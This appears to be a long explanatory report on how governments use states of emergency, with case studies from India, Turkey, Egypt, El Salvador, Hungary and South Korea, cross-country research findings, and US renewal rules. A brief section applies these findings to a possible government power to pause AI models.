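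India's 42nd Amendment of December 1976 barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments and lengthened parliament's term from five years to six. The Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Forty-third Amendment)* (1977), which began undoing these changes, describes several of the earlier amendment's articles as written to limit the courts' power to review laws. Parliament had also twice used its emergency powers to postpone the election due in early 1976.

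In January 1977, Gandhi called an election. Historians still argue about why. She may have believed reports that she would win, and may have wanted a mandate that foreign critics would respect. She released most of the opposition leaders, who united against her, and she lost both the election and her own seat. The Emergency ended on 21 March. Voters in the north were especially angry about the sterilisation campaign, in which doctors performed 10.7 million operations in two years while several states denied rations, housing or jobs to people who refused. Gandhi had amended the constitution almost at will, and Indian law did not require her to hold the election when she did.

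### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

Turkey's emergency began with a real attack on the state. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to seize power. Its aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died resisting the coup. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose movement had once been President Erdoğan's ally. On 20 July the government declared a three-month state of emergency, which parliament approved and then extended seven times.

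During Turkey's two-year state of emergency after the 2016 coup attempt, the cabinet, chaired by President Erdoğan, issued more than thirty decrees with the force of law. Many had lists of names attached. A teacher or police officer on a list lost their job at once, without a hearing, and was barred from working for the state again. The decrees dismissed over 125,000 public employees and closed well over a hundred media outlets, as well as private schools, universities and associations. The judicial council had suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt, so quickly that critics concluded the lists already existed. A commission set up in 2017 to hear appeals eventually reinstated about one applicant in seven.

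The dismissals went well beyond people who could plausibly have helped the plotters, and included academics who had signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas. In November 2016 police arrested Selahattin Demirtaş and Figen Yüksekdağ, joint leaders of the largely Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party, the third-largest in parliament. The emergency made the arrests easier, but they did not legally depend on it, because parliament had lifted the two leaders' immunity in May, before the coup attempt. An emergency decree did let the interior ministry replace elected mayors with appointed trustees, and the ministry replaced most of the party's mayors this way.

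In January 2017 Turkey's parliament voted to put a package of constitutional amendments to a referendum, with 339 votes in favour, nine more than required. The package abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president control of the cabinet, the right to call new elections, and the power to issue decrees on executive matters outside a state of emergency. It limited presidents to two five-year terms, but let them run for a third if parliament cut the second short.

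The referendum took place on 16 April, during the state of emergency. Provincial governors had used emergency powers to restrict meetings, and a decree in February had removed the election board's power to punish private broadcasters for one-sided coverage. International observers judged that the two sides had not competed on equal terms. On voting day, the board decided to count ballots that lacked the official stamp. The result was 51.4% in favour.

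Nobody can show how a fair campaign would have ended. Erdoğan was popular, the coup attempt had made him more so, and he had wanted a presidential system for years. But the contest was so close that restrictions on the losing side could easily have decided it. He won the first presidential election under the new system in June 2018, while the emergency was still in force and Demirtaş was running against him from prison.

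Turkey's state of emergency lapsed in July 2018. Parliament immediately passed a law keeping several emergency powers for three more years, including dismissal of public employees and longer detention, and later extended parts of it. The constitutional amendments adopted during the emergency had no end date. In India, a new parliamentary majority reversed most of the changes Indira Gandhi had made during her emergency. Turkey's parliament could do the same, but Erdoğan's opponents have not yet won enough seats to try.

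### Egypt, 1981 to 2012

Soldiers sympathetic to an Islamist group shot Egypt's President Anwar Sadat at a parade on 6 October 1981. His deputy, Hosni Mubarak, took over, and the authorities declared an emergency under a 1958 law. An earlier emergency under the same law had lasted from the 1967 war until 1980, about eighteen months before the shooting. Mubarak kept the new emergency in force throughout his presidency, which lasted until February 2011.

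Egypt's emergency law let the security services arrest and hold people without charge, search without a warrant, ban meetings and censor publications. The president could send cases to special courts whose judgments nobody could appeal, although he had to confirm them and could order a retrial. He could also have civilians tried by military judges. Parliament had to approve each extension of the law, later for up to three years at a time, but Mubarak's party always had a large majority there.

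These powers directly affected elections. The police rounded up members of the Muslim Brotherhood, the largest opposition movement, before parliamentary votes. After a civilian court threw out charges against Khairat al-Shater, one of its leaders, Mubarak had him tried by a military court, which sentenced him to seven years in 2008. In 2001 a court also sentenced the liberal sociologist Saad Eddin Ibrahim, whose research centre trained election monitors, to seven years in prison. One charge was taking foreign money without permission, which an order under the emergency law had made a crime. Egypt's highest appeal court acquitted him two years later.

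Egypt faced armed violence during its state of emergency. Militants fought the state in the 1990s, and in 1997 they killed 62 people, most of them tourists, at a temple in Luxor. But the violence rose and fell while the emergency stayed the same, which weakens the government's case for it. In his 2005 campaign, Mubarak promised to replace the emergency with an anti-terrorism law. Parliament instead extended it in 2006, 2008 and 2010, the last time with a promise to use it only against terrorism and drug trafficking. The generals who replaced Mubarak let it expire on 31 May 2012 but did not repeal the 1958 emergency law, and a later president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, governed under a new emergency from 2017 to 2021.

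### El Salvador since March 2022

El Salvador's constitution allows a suspension of rights for only 30 days at a time, a far shorter period than Egypt's. In March 2022 gangs killed 62 people in one day, and on March 27 the Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception at President Nayib Bukele's request. AP (2026) reports that the state of exception lets the authorities hold a suspect for 15 days without a hearing, up from 72 hours, and intercept communications without a court order. It also suspends the right to a lawyer and the right to know the reasons for an arrest. The first decree also restricted freedom of association, but the later ones do not.

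El Salvador's Legislative Assembly has extended the country's state of exception every month since it began. On 24 November 2026 it approved the 57th extension, to 26 December, by 57 votes to one, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). The majority waived the committee stage, as it usually does. If the Assembly failed to pass a new decree, the suspended rights would return automatically, according to Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026).

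By the government's count in November, the authorities had detained 93,694 people and courts had convicted more than 12,500, or about 13% (Infobae, *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción*, 2026). Bukele has said that the state released 8,000 innocent people. The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario counts at least 580 deaths in custody and believes that 94% of the dead had no gang profile (Diario Co Latino, *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más*, 2026). These figures come from an advocacy group, but the prisons are closed to most outsiders and the official record is hard to check. Ending the emergency would not by itself free anybody, because detainees would remain subject to their court cases, as the criminologist Misael Rivas pointed out in Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026).

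El Salvador's official homicide count fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. The decline had begun years earlier, and the count leaves out some killings, but few Salvadorans doubt that their streets are safer. Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a deputy from Bukele's party cited a CID Gallup poll that put support for Bukele's security policy at 95%.

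El Salvador's government has changed its reasons for renewing the emergency as reported homicides have fallen. In 2022 it pointed to dozens of murders. In November 2026 it reported 1,377 days without a homicide under Bukele, and justified another month by citing encrypted messages, extortion, and attempts to recruit minors into groups that copy gang symbols. The government can use such reasons to renew the emergency indefinitely, because it can treat low crime as proof that the emergency is working and any gang tattoo or suspicious phone as proof that the threat persists.

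Bukele captured the institutions that might have stopped him without emergency powers. In May 2021, ten months before the emergency began, his new majority in the Assembly dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. That September, their replacements ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade. He won a second term in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

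Nayib Bukele's party cut El Salvador's Legislative Assembly from 84 seats to 60, and with its allies it now holds 57. In January 2025 the Assembly changed the rule that two successive Assemblies must approve a constitutional amendment, so that one could do it alone with three-quarters of the votes. On 31 July, in a single sitting, deputies used the new rule and voted 57 to 3 to remove presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six, abolish the second round of voting and bring the next election forward to 2027.

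The emergency gave the president the popularity that made it easy to stay in power, and a police force that could arrest almost anyone with little explanation. Some of his supporters would answer that voters are entitled to keep a leader they keep electing. That is a fair reply to the claim that he holds office against the voters' will, for which there is little evidence. But voters who later change their minds will face a president with no term limit, a court his party chose, and a police force operating while three rights are still suspended.

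### Hungary, 2020 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a "state of danger" over the coronavirus on 11 March 2020. This let it issue decrees that overrode statutes. The constitution allowed a state of danger after natural disasters and industrial accidents but did not mention epidemics, and lawyers disputed whether an ordinary statute could add them. On 30 March parliament authorised the government to keep its decrees in force until the danger ended, without setting an end date. After criticism from across Europe, the government ended the state of danger in June. It declared a second in November, which parliament extended repeatedly, finally to 1 June 2022.

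By the spring of 2022, the pandemic was a poor reason for Hungary's government to rule by decree. On 24 May parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger in response to a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country. Orbán declared one the same day, citing the war in Ukraine. Opposition politicians objected that he wanted to avoid consulting parliament (Interfax-Ukraine, *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary*, 2026). The war was real and Hungary had taken in refugees, but the government kept its power to rule by decree almost without a break while the justification changed from the pandemic to the war.

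Orbán's party had two-thirds of the seats throughout and could have passed nearly anything as a statute, but decrees let it skip the debate and act quickly against particular opponents. In April 2020, six months after the opposition had won Budapest and several other cities, the government took half the political parties' state funding and the local share of car tax for its pandemic fund. A further decree redirected a Samsung factory's business taxes from Göd, an opposition-run town, to a county council that Orbán's party controlled. In February 2022 another decree, justified on public health grounds, weakened teachers' right to strike. Later decrees taxed the windfall profits of banks and energy companies.

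Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán despite his emergency powers. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026, and the state of danger ended on 14 May. *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) cites local reports of more than 170 decrees issued on the grounds of the Ukraine war alone. So many were still in force that Magyar, who had promised to end rule by decree, first asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to the end of May. He argued that 150 to 160 laws would need changing, and Hungarian media warned of legal chaos if the decrees all lapsed at once (Do Rzeczy's *Stan wyjątkowy na Węgrzech*).

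Hungary's new parliament passed a transitional law and let the state of emergency expire on schedule. According to Kurir's *MAĐAR UKINUO VANREDNO STANJE KOJE JE UVELA ORBANOVA VLADA!* (2026), the law kept price margin limits, fuel price rules, a loan moratorium for farmers and some of the wider police powers as ordinary legislation. No new emergency had been declared by November, when the European Commission noted the change but found that concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight remained (EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026)).

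Six years of decrees had become part of how taxes, shops and police stations worked, so even a government elected to end them could not do so immediately. Orbán's defeat in 2026 also suggests that his emergency did less to keep him in office than the election law and friendly media he had put in place before 2020, though these were not enough to win him that election either.

### South Korea, December 2024

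President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. He said he was acting against "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea within the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and had been impeaching his officials and cutting his budget. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Soldiers flew to the parliament building by helicopter and tried to reach the chamber. Citizens, lawmakers and staff barricaded the entrances (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*).

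About two and a half hours after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in a televised broadcast, 190 of the National Assembly's 300 members had got into the building, some by climbing the fence. All 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it before dawn, about six hours after it began. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, which suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025, and his liberal rival Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election in June.

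South Korea's constitution helped prevent President Yoon from keeping martial law in force. Article 77 obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so the opposition could end it without votes from his party. The article allows special measures against the press, public meetings, the government and the courts, but not against the Assembly. The president also lacks the power to dissolve the legislature, which Hindenburg used in July 1930 after the Reichstag annulled his decree. Yoon could therefore avoid defeat only by physically preventing the vote, which would have been plainly illegal.

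President Yoon Suk Yeol came close to keeping South Korea under martial law in December 2024. If the troops had arrived an hour earlier, or had fired, legislators might never have reached the chamber to vote against it. The Constitutional Court credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Many South Koreans remembered military rule, which ended only in the late 1980s, and they watched the assault live on their phones. The rule allowing the legislature to end martial law also needed a majority that wanted to use it. El Salvador's emergency lapses after a month unless the legislature extends it, and deputies have voted 57 times to do so.

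South Korea's president must consult the cabinet before declaring martial law. Yoon called in 11 members shortly before his declaration and, by several accounts, only informed them of his decision. He left out nine others or told them too late, and his office later falsified the proclamation to cover this up and then destroyed it. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for those acts and for using his guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). The duty to consult did not stop him, but breaching it was an offence that prosecutors could prove from attendance lists and documents without establishing what he intended.

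Yoon's intentions were central to his main trial. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had meant to paralyse the National Assembly for a considerable time and to arrest political opponents, including the leader of his own party. Yoon maintains that the opposition was abusing its legislative power and that he only wanted to warn it. On appeal the prosecution has again asked for the death penalty, though South Korea has executed nobody since 1997. The Seoul High Court will give its verdict on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

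Former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drones sent to Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors allege he ordered the flights to raise tension with North Korea and create the conditions for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the North's trash-carrying balloons. If the conviction stands, the courts will have found that he tried to create the emergency he needed to justify martial law. Careful drafting of an emergency law gives little protection against that unless someone other than the president examines the evidence.

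### India's repair: the 44th Amendment

The Janata government that defeated Gandhi rewrote the emergency provisions in 1978 in response to her government's abuses. Shanti Bhushan, the law minister, negotiated the bill with the opposition parties, including Gandhi's former colleagues, because he needed votes from outside his coalition. The table lists what Gandhi's government had done and how the Parliament of India responded in *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment)* (1978).

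| During the Emergency | After the 44th Amendment |
|---|---|
| The president cited "internal disturbance" | The ground is "armed rebellion", besides war and external aggression |
| He signed before the cabinet had met | He needs the cabinet's decision in writing |
| A bare majority in each house could approve, after which the emergency had no end date | Each house must approve within a month, by a majority of all its members and two-thirds of those voting, and again every six months |
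| The 38th Amendment stopped courts from questioning the proclamation | Parliament repealed that bar |
| Detainees could not go to court to defend their life and liberty | No emergency order can suspend that right of access |
| The 39th Amendment protected Gandhi's election from the courts | Parliament repealed Article 329A and took MISA and the election laws off the protected list |
| Censors cut reports of parliamentary debates | The constitution protects substantially true reports of them, unless published with malice |
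| Parliament's term grew to six years | The term is five years again |

Other clauses made it harder to get round parliament. The Lok Sabha can now end an emergency by a simple majority, and the president must comply. One-tenth of its members can force a special sitting within fourteen days to consider this, so a government cannot avoid the question by keeping the house in recess. Unlike the Weimar constitution, the clauses also limit what a government can gain by dissolving the house. The Rajya Sabha can approve an emergency while there is no lower house, but the proclamation lapses thirty days after the new Lok Sabha first meets unless that house approves it too.

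Bhushan told the Lok Sabha (1978) that he hoped no government could now take away people's freedoms without "an almost total consensus in the country". The new special majority, which includes two-thirds of members voting, cannot guarantee that. The Lok Sabha had approved Gandhi's Emergency in July 1975 by 336 votes to 59, which would have satisfied the new rule, and the 39th Amendment passed by the same kind of majority. Jailing opponents makes two-thirds easier to reach because jailed members cannot vote. The narrower ground of armed rebellion and the right of access to a court would have hindered Gandhi more. No rebels had taken up arms in June 1975, and a judge could have asked the government for evidence of a rebellion.

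Two of the reforms never took effect. The bill would have required a referendum for any amendment that impaired democracy, fundamental rights, free elections or judicial independence, but the Rajya Sabha, where Gandhi's old party was still strong, removed that requirement. Parliament enacted the second, which barred holding anyone in preventive detention for more than two months unless a board of judges, chosen on the recommendation of the High Court's chief justice, found sufficient cause. But the act let the government choose a separate starting date for each section, and no government has ever chosen one for that section.

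## What cross-country studies find

Indira Gandhi's and Erdoğan's emergencies are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often emergencies go badly. Some scholarly comparisons have the same problem. In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) studied South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all stable democracies that later declined. They found that leaders exploited emergencies in three ways: using formal emergency powers, using other powers that worked in much the same way, and describing ordinary political aims as urgent. But the sample includes no democracy that came through unharmed, so it can't show how often emergencies do harm. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study acknowledges that many democracies have come through them unharmed.

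In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) counted at least 137 countries that had one or more states of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Over roughly forty years, researchers recorded only 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down, with or without an emergency. Most emergencies therefore cannot have ended in democratic decline or breakdown, partly because some of the 137 countries were already dictatorships.

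### How much the risk rises

The most direct estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. The size of the increase evidently depends on choices in the analysis.

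How much a 75% increase matters depends on the starting risk, which we can roughly estimate from the authors' figures. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), their summary for general readers, reports 54 cases of decline. Sixty democracies observed for 43 years give at most 2,580 country-years, and 54 divided by 2,580 is about 2% a year. The true rate would be higher if some of the sixty were democracies for only part of the period, and lower if some of the 54 cases happened in other countries. Still, 2% is plausible, because the chance that a country slips into a more autocratic type of regime is roughly 4% over any two years.

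The table applies both estimates to a starting risk of 2%.

| | Risk of decline in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency | 2% | 18% |
| Emergency, using the 59% estimate | 3.2% | 28% |
| Emergency, using the 75% estimate | 3.5% | 30% |

In a hundred country-years of emergency, we would expect three or four declines to begin, compared with two in the same period without an emergency. Being under emergency adds about one and a half percentage points to the risk over a single year and about twelve over a decade, if the yearly risk stays constant. The whole table is a forecast of harm only if the emergency causes the difference.

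The summary in Good Authority also reports that 86% of democracies already in significant decline while under an emergency ended up collapsing. That figure does not apply to all democracies that declare an emergency. The summary gives no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so the 86% may mainly show how hard any serious decline is to reverse.

### Cause or symptom

A leader who already wants to weaken parliament and the courts has more reason than other leaders to declare an emergency. So democracies could decline more often during emergencies even if emergency powers themselves did no harm.

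An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 10 out of 100 democracies have leaders who want to entrench themselves, and that each of these 10 has a 10% chance of decline in a given year, whatever powers its leader holds. The other 90 each have a 1% chance. Half of the leaders who want to entrench themselves declare an emergency, as do a fifth of the others. The average risk is then 3.0% in the 23 countries with an emergency and 1.6% in the 77 without. The risk is 87% higher in the countries with an emergency, a larger increase than Lührmann and Rooney found, even though the emergency powers in this example have no effect.

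Lührmann and Rooney partly address the problem by controlling for other factors that affect democracies, such as economic development and inequality. This works only for factors that have been measured, and nobody has a reliable measure of a leader's intentions. They acknowledged the difficulty in 2019, comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. Hungary fits the comparison because Orbán was already weakening the courts and the press in 2010, years before the pandemic emergency.

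There may also be some double counting. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, for example, measures civil liberties and oversight of the executive. An emergency usually restricts both, so such an index can show a democratic decline during the emergency even if the government later gives every power back.

The crisis that leads a government to declare an emergency can itself harm democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: through emergency powers, through the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and through populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two are the most likely. If so, a country's democracy could decline after a bombing whether or not its government declared an emergency.

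Natural disasters offer a better test because leaders cannot cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a conference paper on consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, Peltz separated emergencies by cause. Democracy tended to decline with emergencies over human-caused domestic events, but not with those over natural disasters. This counts against the view that emergency power corrupts whoever holds it, because if it did, democracy should decline after natural disasters too.

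Selection would explain the difference, since a leader has far more freedom to decide that a protest is an emergency than that a flood is. But the two kinds of emergency also call for different powers. A government facing unrest wants to detain people and ban meetings, which helps it against its opponents, while a government facing a flood mostly needs boats and money. Peltz cannot fully separate these explanations by comparing types of emergency, and both probably contribute.

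### Whether the rules make a difference

If ambition were the whole story, the wording of an emergency clause would hardly matter. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, built an index that makes it possible to test this. It scores six features of a constitution's emergency provisions. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency:

- who may declare it
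- who must approve it
- what grounds the constitution accepts

The other three concern what the executive gains:

- whether it may dissolve parliament
- whether it may suspend basic rights
- whether it may seize property and censor the media

Each half of the index runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rules that favour the executive. Weimar Germany would have scored near the top, because its president could declare an emergency alone and dissolve the Reichstag.

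Governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes it easy. They also seem to declare them more often where the constitution has no emergency provisions, usually by relying on ordinary statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt found signs that even governments installed by military coups respect constitutional limits on declaring an emergency. These findings are correlations, and countries that write strict rules may have had cautious politicians to begin with.

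One study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 compared death tolls under different constitutions, controlling for how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this result.

The pattern was much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which weakens the authors' explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. Powers that nobody had activated can hardly have caused the deaths directly, though the authors reply that a constitution may shape how a government behaves even without a declaration. Countries with wide emergency powers may also be worse governed in ways that the statistics miss, because countries don't get their constitutions at random, even if disasters strike at random. The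 study is good evidence that wide powers fail to save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

The results for terrorism have a similar weakness. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Repression generally rose substantially after a government declared an emergency, and countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. But governments declare emergencies when they expect more violence, so the later attacks do not prove that the emergency failed. They also found fewer declarations in election years, supposedly because governments think emergencies are unpopular. Leaders who use an emergency to win an election therefore seem unusual.

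Governments also break the constitutional rules on emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Surprisingly, emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them.

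Second chambers may still be useful despite this finding. An extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break, and the data omit emergencies that governments decided not to declare because they expected to lose the vote. Legality is also a poor measure of harm. Most lawyers at the time accepted the Weimar decrees of 1930 as lawful, and El Salvador's Assembly votes for each monthly renewal of the country's state of emergency.

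Institutions seem to affect how much governments abuse emergency powers. Peltz reports less abuse in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate, and finds that the design of the emergency rules also matters. Even a good rule may need somebody outside the government to use it. In South Korea, for example, the opposition held the Assembly and could vote to end martial law.

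### The pandemic as a test

In early 2020 almost every government faced the same virus at about the same time. By 10 May, 99 of them, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Researchers could therefore compare responses without having to account for different types of emergency, such as a riot in one country and a civil war in another.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, asked whether public health or political advantage better explained which governments declared an emergency over Covid-19. They concluded that political incentives, such as how easy it was to declare one and what the executive stood to gain, explained much of the difference. They also counted actions against journalists, including arrests, new restrictions and crackdowns on "fake news", and judged that many governments had used the virus as a pretext to curb the media. Comparing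 governments that faced a common threat removes one source of bias, but those governments still chose whether to declare an emergency, and the ones that already disliked the press may have been quicker to do so. The count of actions against journalists began with reports from a network of European journals. Bjørnskov and Voigt added their own searches, but the count may still be less complete for other regions.

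Many governments issued executive decrees instead of declaring a state of emergency. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees, and India's government imposed its national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Many people in both countries have bad memories of past states of emergency. A study that counts only formal declarations will record such governments as having had no emergency, which can bias the results in either direction.

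V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) assessed what governments did, regardless of what they called it. It used nine standards, including whether a government had discriminated, restricted the media, sidelined parliament or the courts, or taken new powers with no end date or oversight. One severe violation was enough for a high-risk rating. The study rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline, 34 at medium risk and 47 at low risk, while another 25 were autocracies with little democracy left to lose.

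These were warnings issued in April 2020, so they do not show how many democracies later declined. The index also raises a country's risk rating one level if its democracy was already in decline. That is sensible in a warning system, but it means researchers cannot use the ratings to separate the effect of emergency measures from the effect of earlier decline. The 47 low-risk countries still show that a government could respond to a deadly emergency without breaking these standards. Maerz and colleagues later compared violations with public health results and found no support for the claim that the violations were needed to save lives.

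In *The Bound Executive* (2021), the law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg argued that courts, legislatures and regional governments had constrained national executives in many countries during the pandemic. They were answering Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who had argued that in a modern crisis public opinion and politics restrain the executive much more than law does. Ginsburg and Versteeg's comparison shows that legal checks can keep working in a crisis. It does not measure how much democratic decline those checks prevented, and independent courts are more common in countries where the risk of decline was already low.

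### A narrow power over a few firms

These studies all deal with national emergencies and the broad powers that come with them. None covers the much narrower power to stop the products of a few companies. An order to suspend an AI model would score on very little of Bjørnskov and Voigt's index, except perhaps the part about property, so the estimated rise from 2% to 3.5% does not apply to such an order.

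The lack of data is not reassuring either, because these studies could miss the most likely kind of abuse. A minister who used a stop order to ruin one company and help its rival might not change a country's democracy score. Better evidence would come from studying powers that officials use against particular firms, such as those to close a bank, ground a type of aircraft or withdraw a drug. Researchers would need to find out how often officials misused those powers and how often courts caught the misuse.

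The findings on why governments declare emergencies may apply better to an AI pause power, because they concern officials' incentives. Governments use a power more often when it is easy to invoke, and some use decrees instead when declaring a formal emergency would be unpopular. An official who could invoke a pause power alone and on vague grounds would probably use it too often.

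## Sunset clauses and renewal votes

Strict rules on who may declare an emergency do little to end one, and legislatures mostly rely on sunset clauses for that. An expiry date is no protection on its own. The Enabling Act of 1933 had one, but Hitler eventually extended the act himself. How far a sunset clause restrains a government depends on who may renew the power, by what majority and how often, and on what happens if nobody acts.

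When parliament doesn't act, the legal default determines whether an emergency continues. Suppose that 45 members of a 100-seat parliament want to keep an emergency, 45 want to end it, and ten would rather not vote. Neither side can reach 51. The emergency ends if the law requires a vote to renew it, but it could go on for years if the law requires a vote to stop it.

After the September 11 attacks, Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) compared several countries' renewal rules in *The Emergency Constitution* and proposed a stricter one. The table compares three of the rules he describes with the American one.

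| Rule | Who may renew | Length of a renewal | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, National Emergencies Act | The president | One year | The emergency ends if the president is silent, but continues if only Congress is |
| Israel, Basic Law | Parliament, by simple majority | Up to one year | The emergency ends |
| South Africa, section 37 | The National Assembly, by a majority of its members the first time and 60% after that | Up to three months | The emergency ends |
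| Poland, Article 230 | The lower house, by simple majority, once only | Up to 60 days | The emergency ends |

Israel has been under a state of emergency since its foundation in 1948.

### Renewal by the president alone

In 1973 the US Senate set up a committee that found four old national emergencies still in force, the oldest from the bank failures of 1933. Little, writing for the History Channel, traces the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to this discovery. The Act ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. It does not define "emergency", and the president alone decides whether one exists. He then tells Congress which statutory powers he will use, of which there are 137, according to GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act*. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the ninety days before the anniversary, he publishes a notice that it will continue.

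Congress meant to have the final say on when an emergency ended. The Act required each house to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, and let the two houses end it by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president, so he could not block it. Lawyers call this a legislative veto.

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, an immigration judge let him remain, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule the judge. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained legislative vetoes. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that Congress can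 end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Before the change, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency if every member voted. Now they also need the signature of the president, who has usually declared or renewed the emergency. If he vetoes the measure, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so he can keep the emergency in place with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

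Congress refused most of the money President Trump wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. On 15 February 2019, he declared an emergency over what he called a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (quoted in Weitzman, 2021) and used it to take money from military construction. Congress voted twice to end the emergency.

| 2019 | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resolution, February and March | 245 to 182 | 59 to 41 | Trump vetoed it |
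| Attempt to override the veto, March | 248 to 181 | No vote | 38 votes short |
| Second resolution, September | 236 to 174 | 54 to 41 | Trump vetoed it |
| Attempt to override the veto, October | No vote | 53 to 36 | 7 votes short |

Under the 1976 rule, the emergency would have ended in March 2019. Instead it lasted until President Biden revoked it in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in office. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

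Congress has also weakened its own power to force a vote on ending an emergency. The National Emergencies Act sets short deadlines, counted in calendar days, for acting on resolutions to end an emergency. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House resolved that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. This stopped the deadlines from running, so members who disliked the tariffs did not have to vote on them.

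The oldest emergency still in force began on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, current to 24 June 2026, lists the latest renewal notice as November 2025. A separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, apparently without consequence.

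The number of US national emergencies in force has grown by about half in seven years. Congress's research service counted 30 at the start of February 2019, according to *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019). The Brennan Center lists 44 that Trump had renewed in the twelve months to 24 June 2026, about a third of which began before 2009. The total also includes emergencies less than a year old, which had not yet needed renewal, such as the one he declared over Brazil in July 2025. In August 2026 Trump declared another, to keep risky foreign equipment out of the electricity grid, according to Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*.

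These totals exaggerate the danger in one respect. Nearly all of the 44 emergencies invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents mostly use to freeze the assets of foreign officials, traffickers and armed groups. Few Americans notice these sanctions, and Congress supports many of them. But presidents can renew emergencies with large effects at home, such as the one at the border, just as easily.

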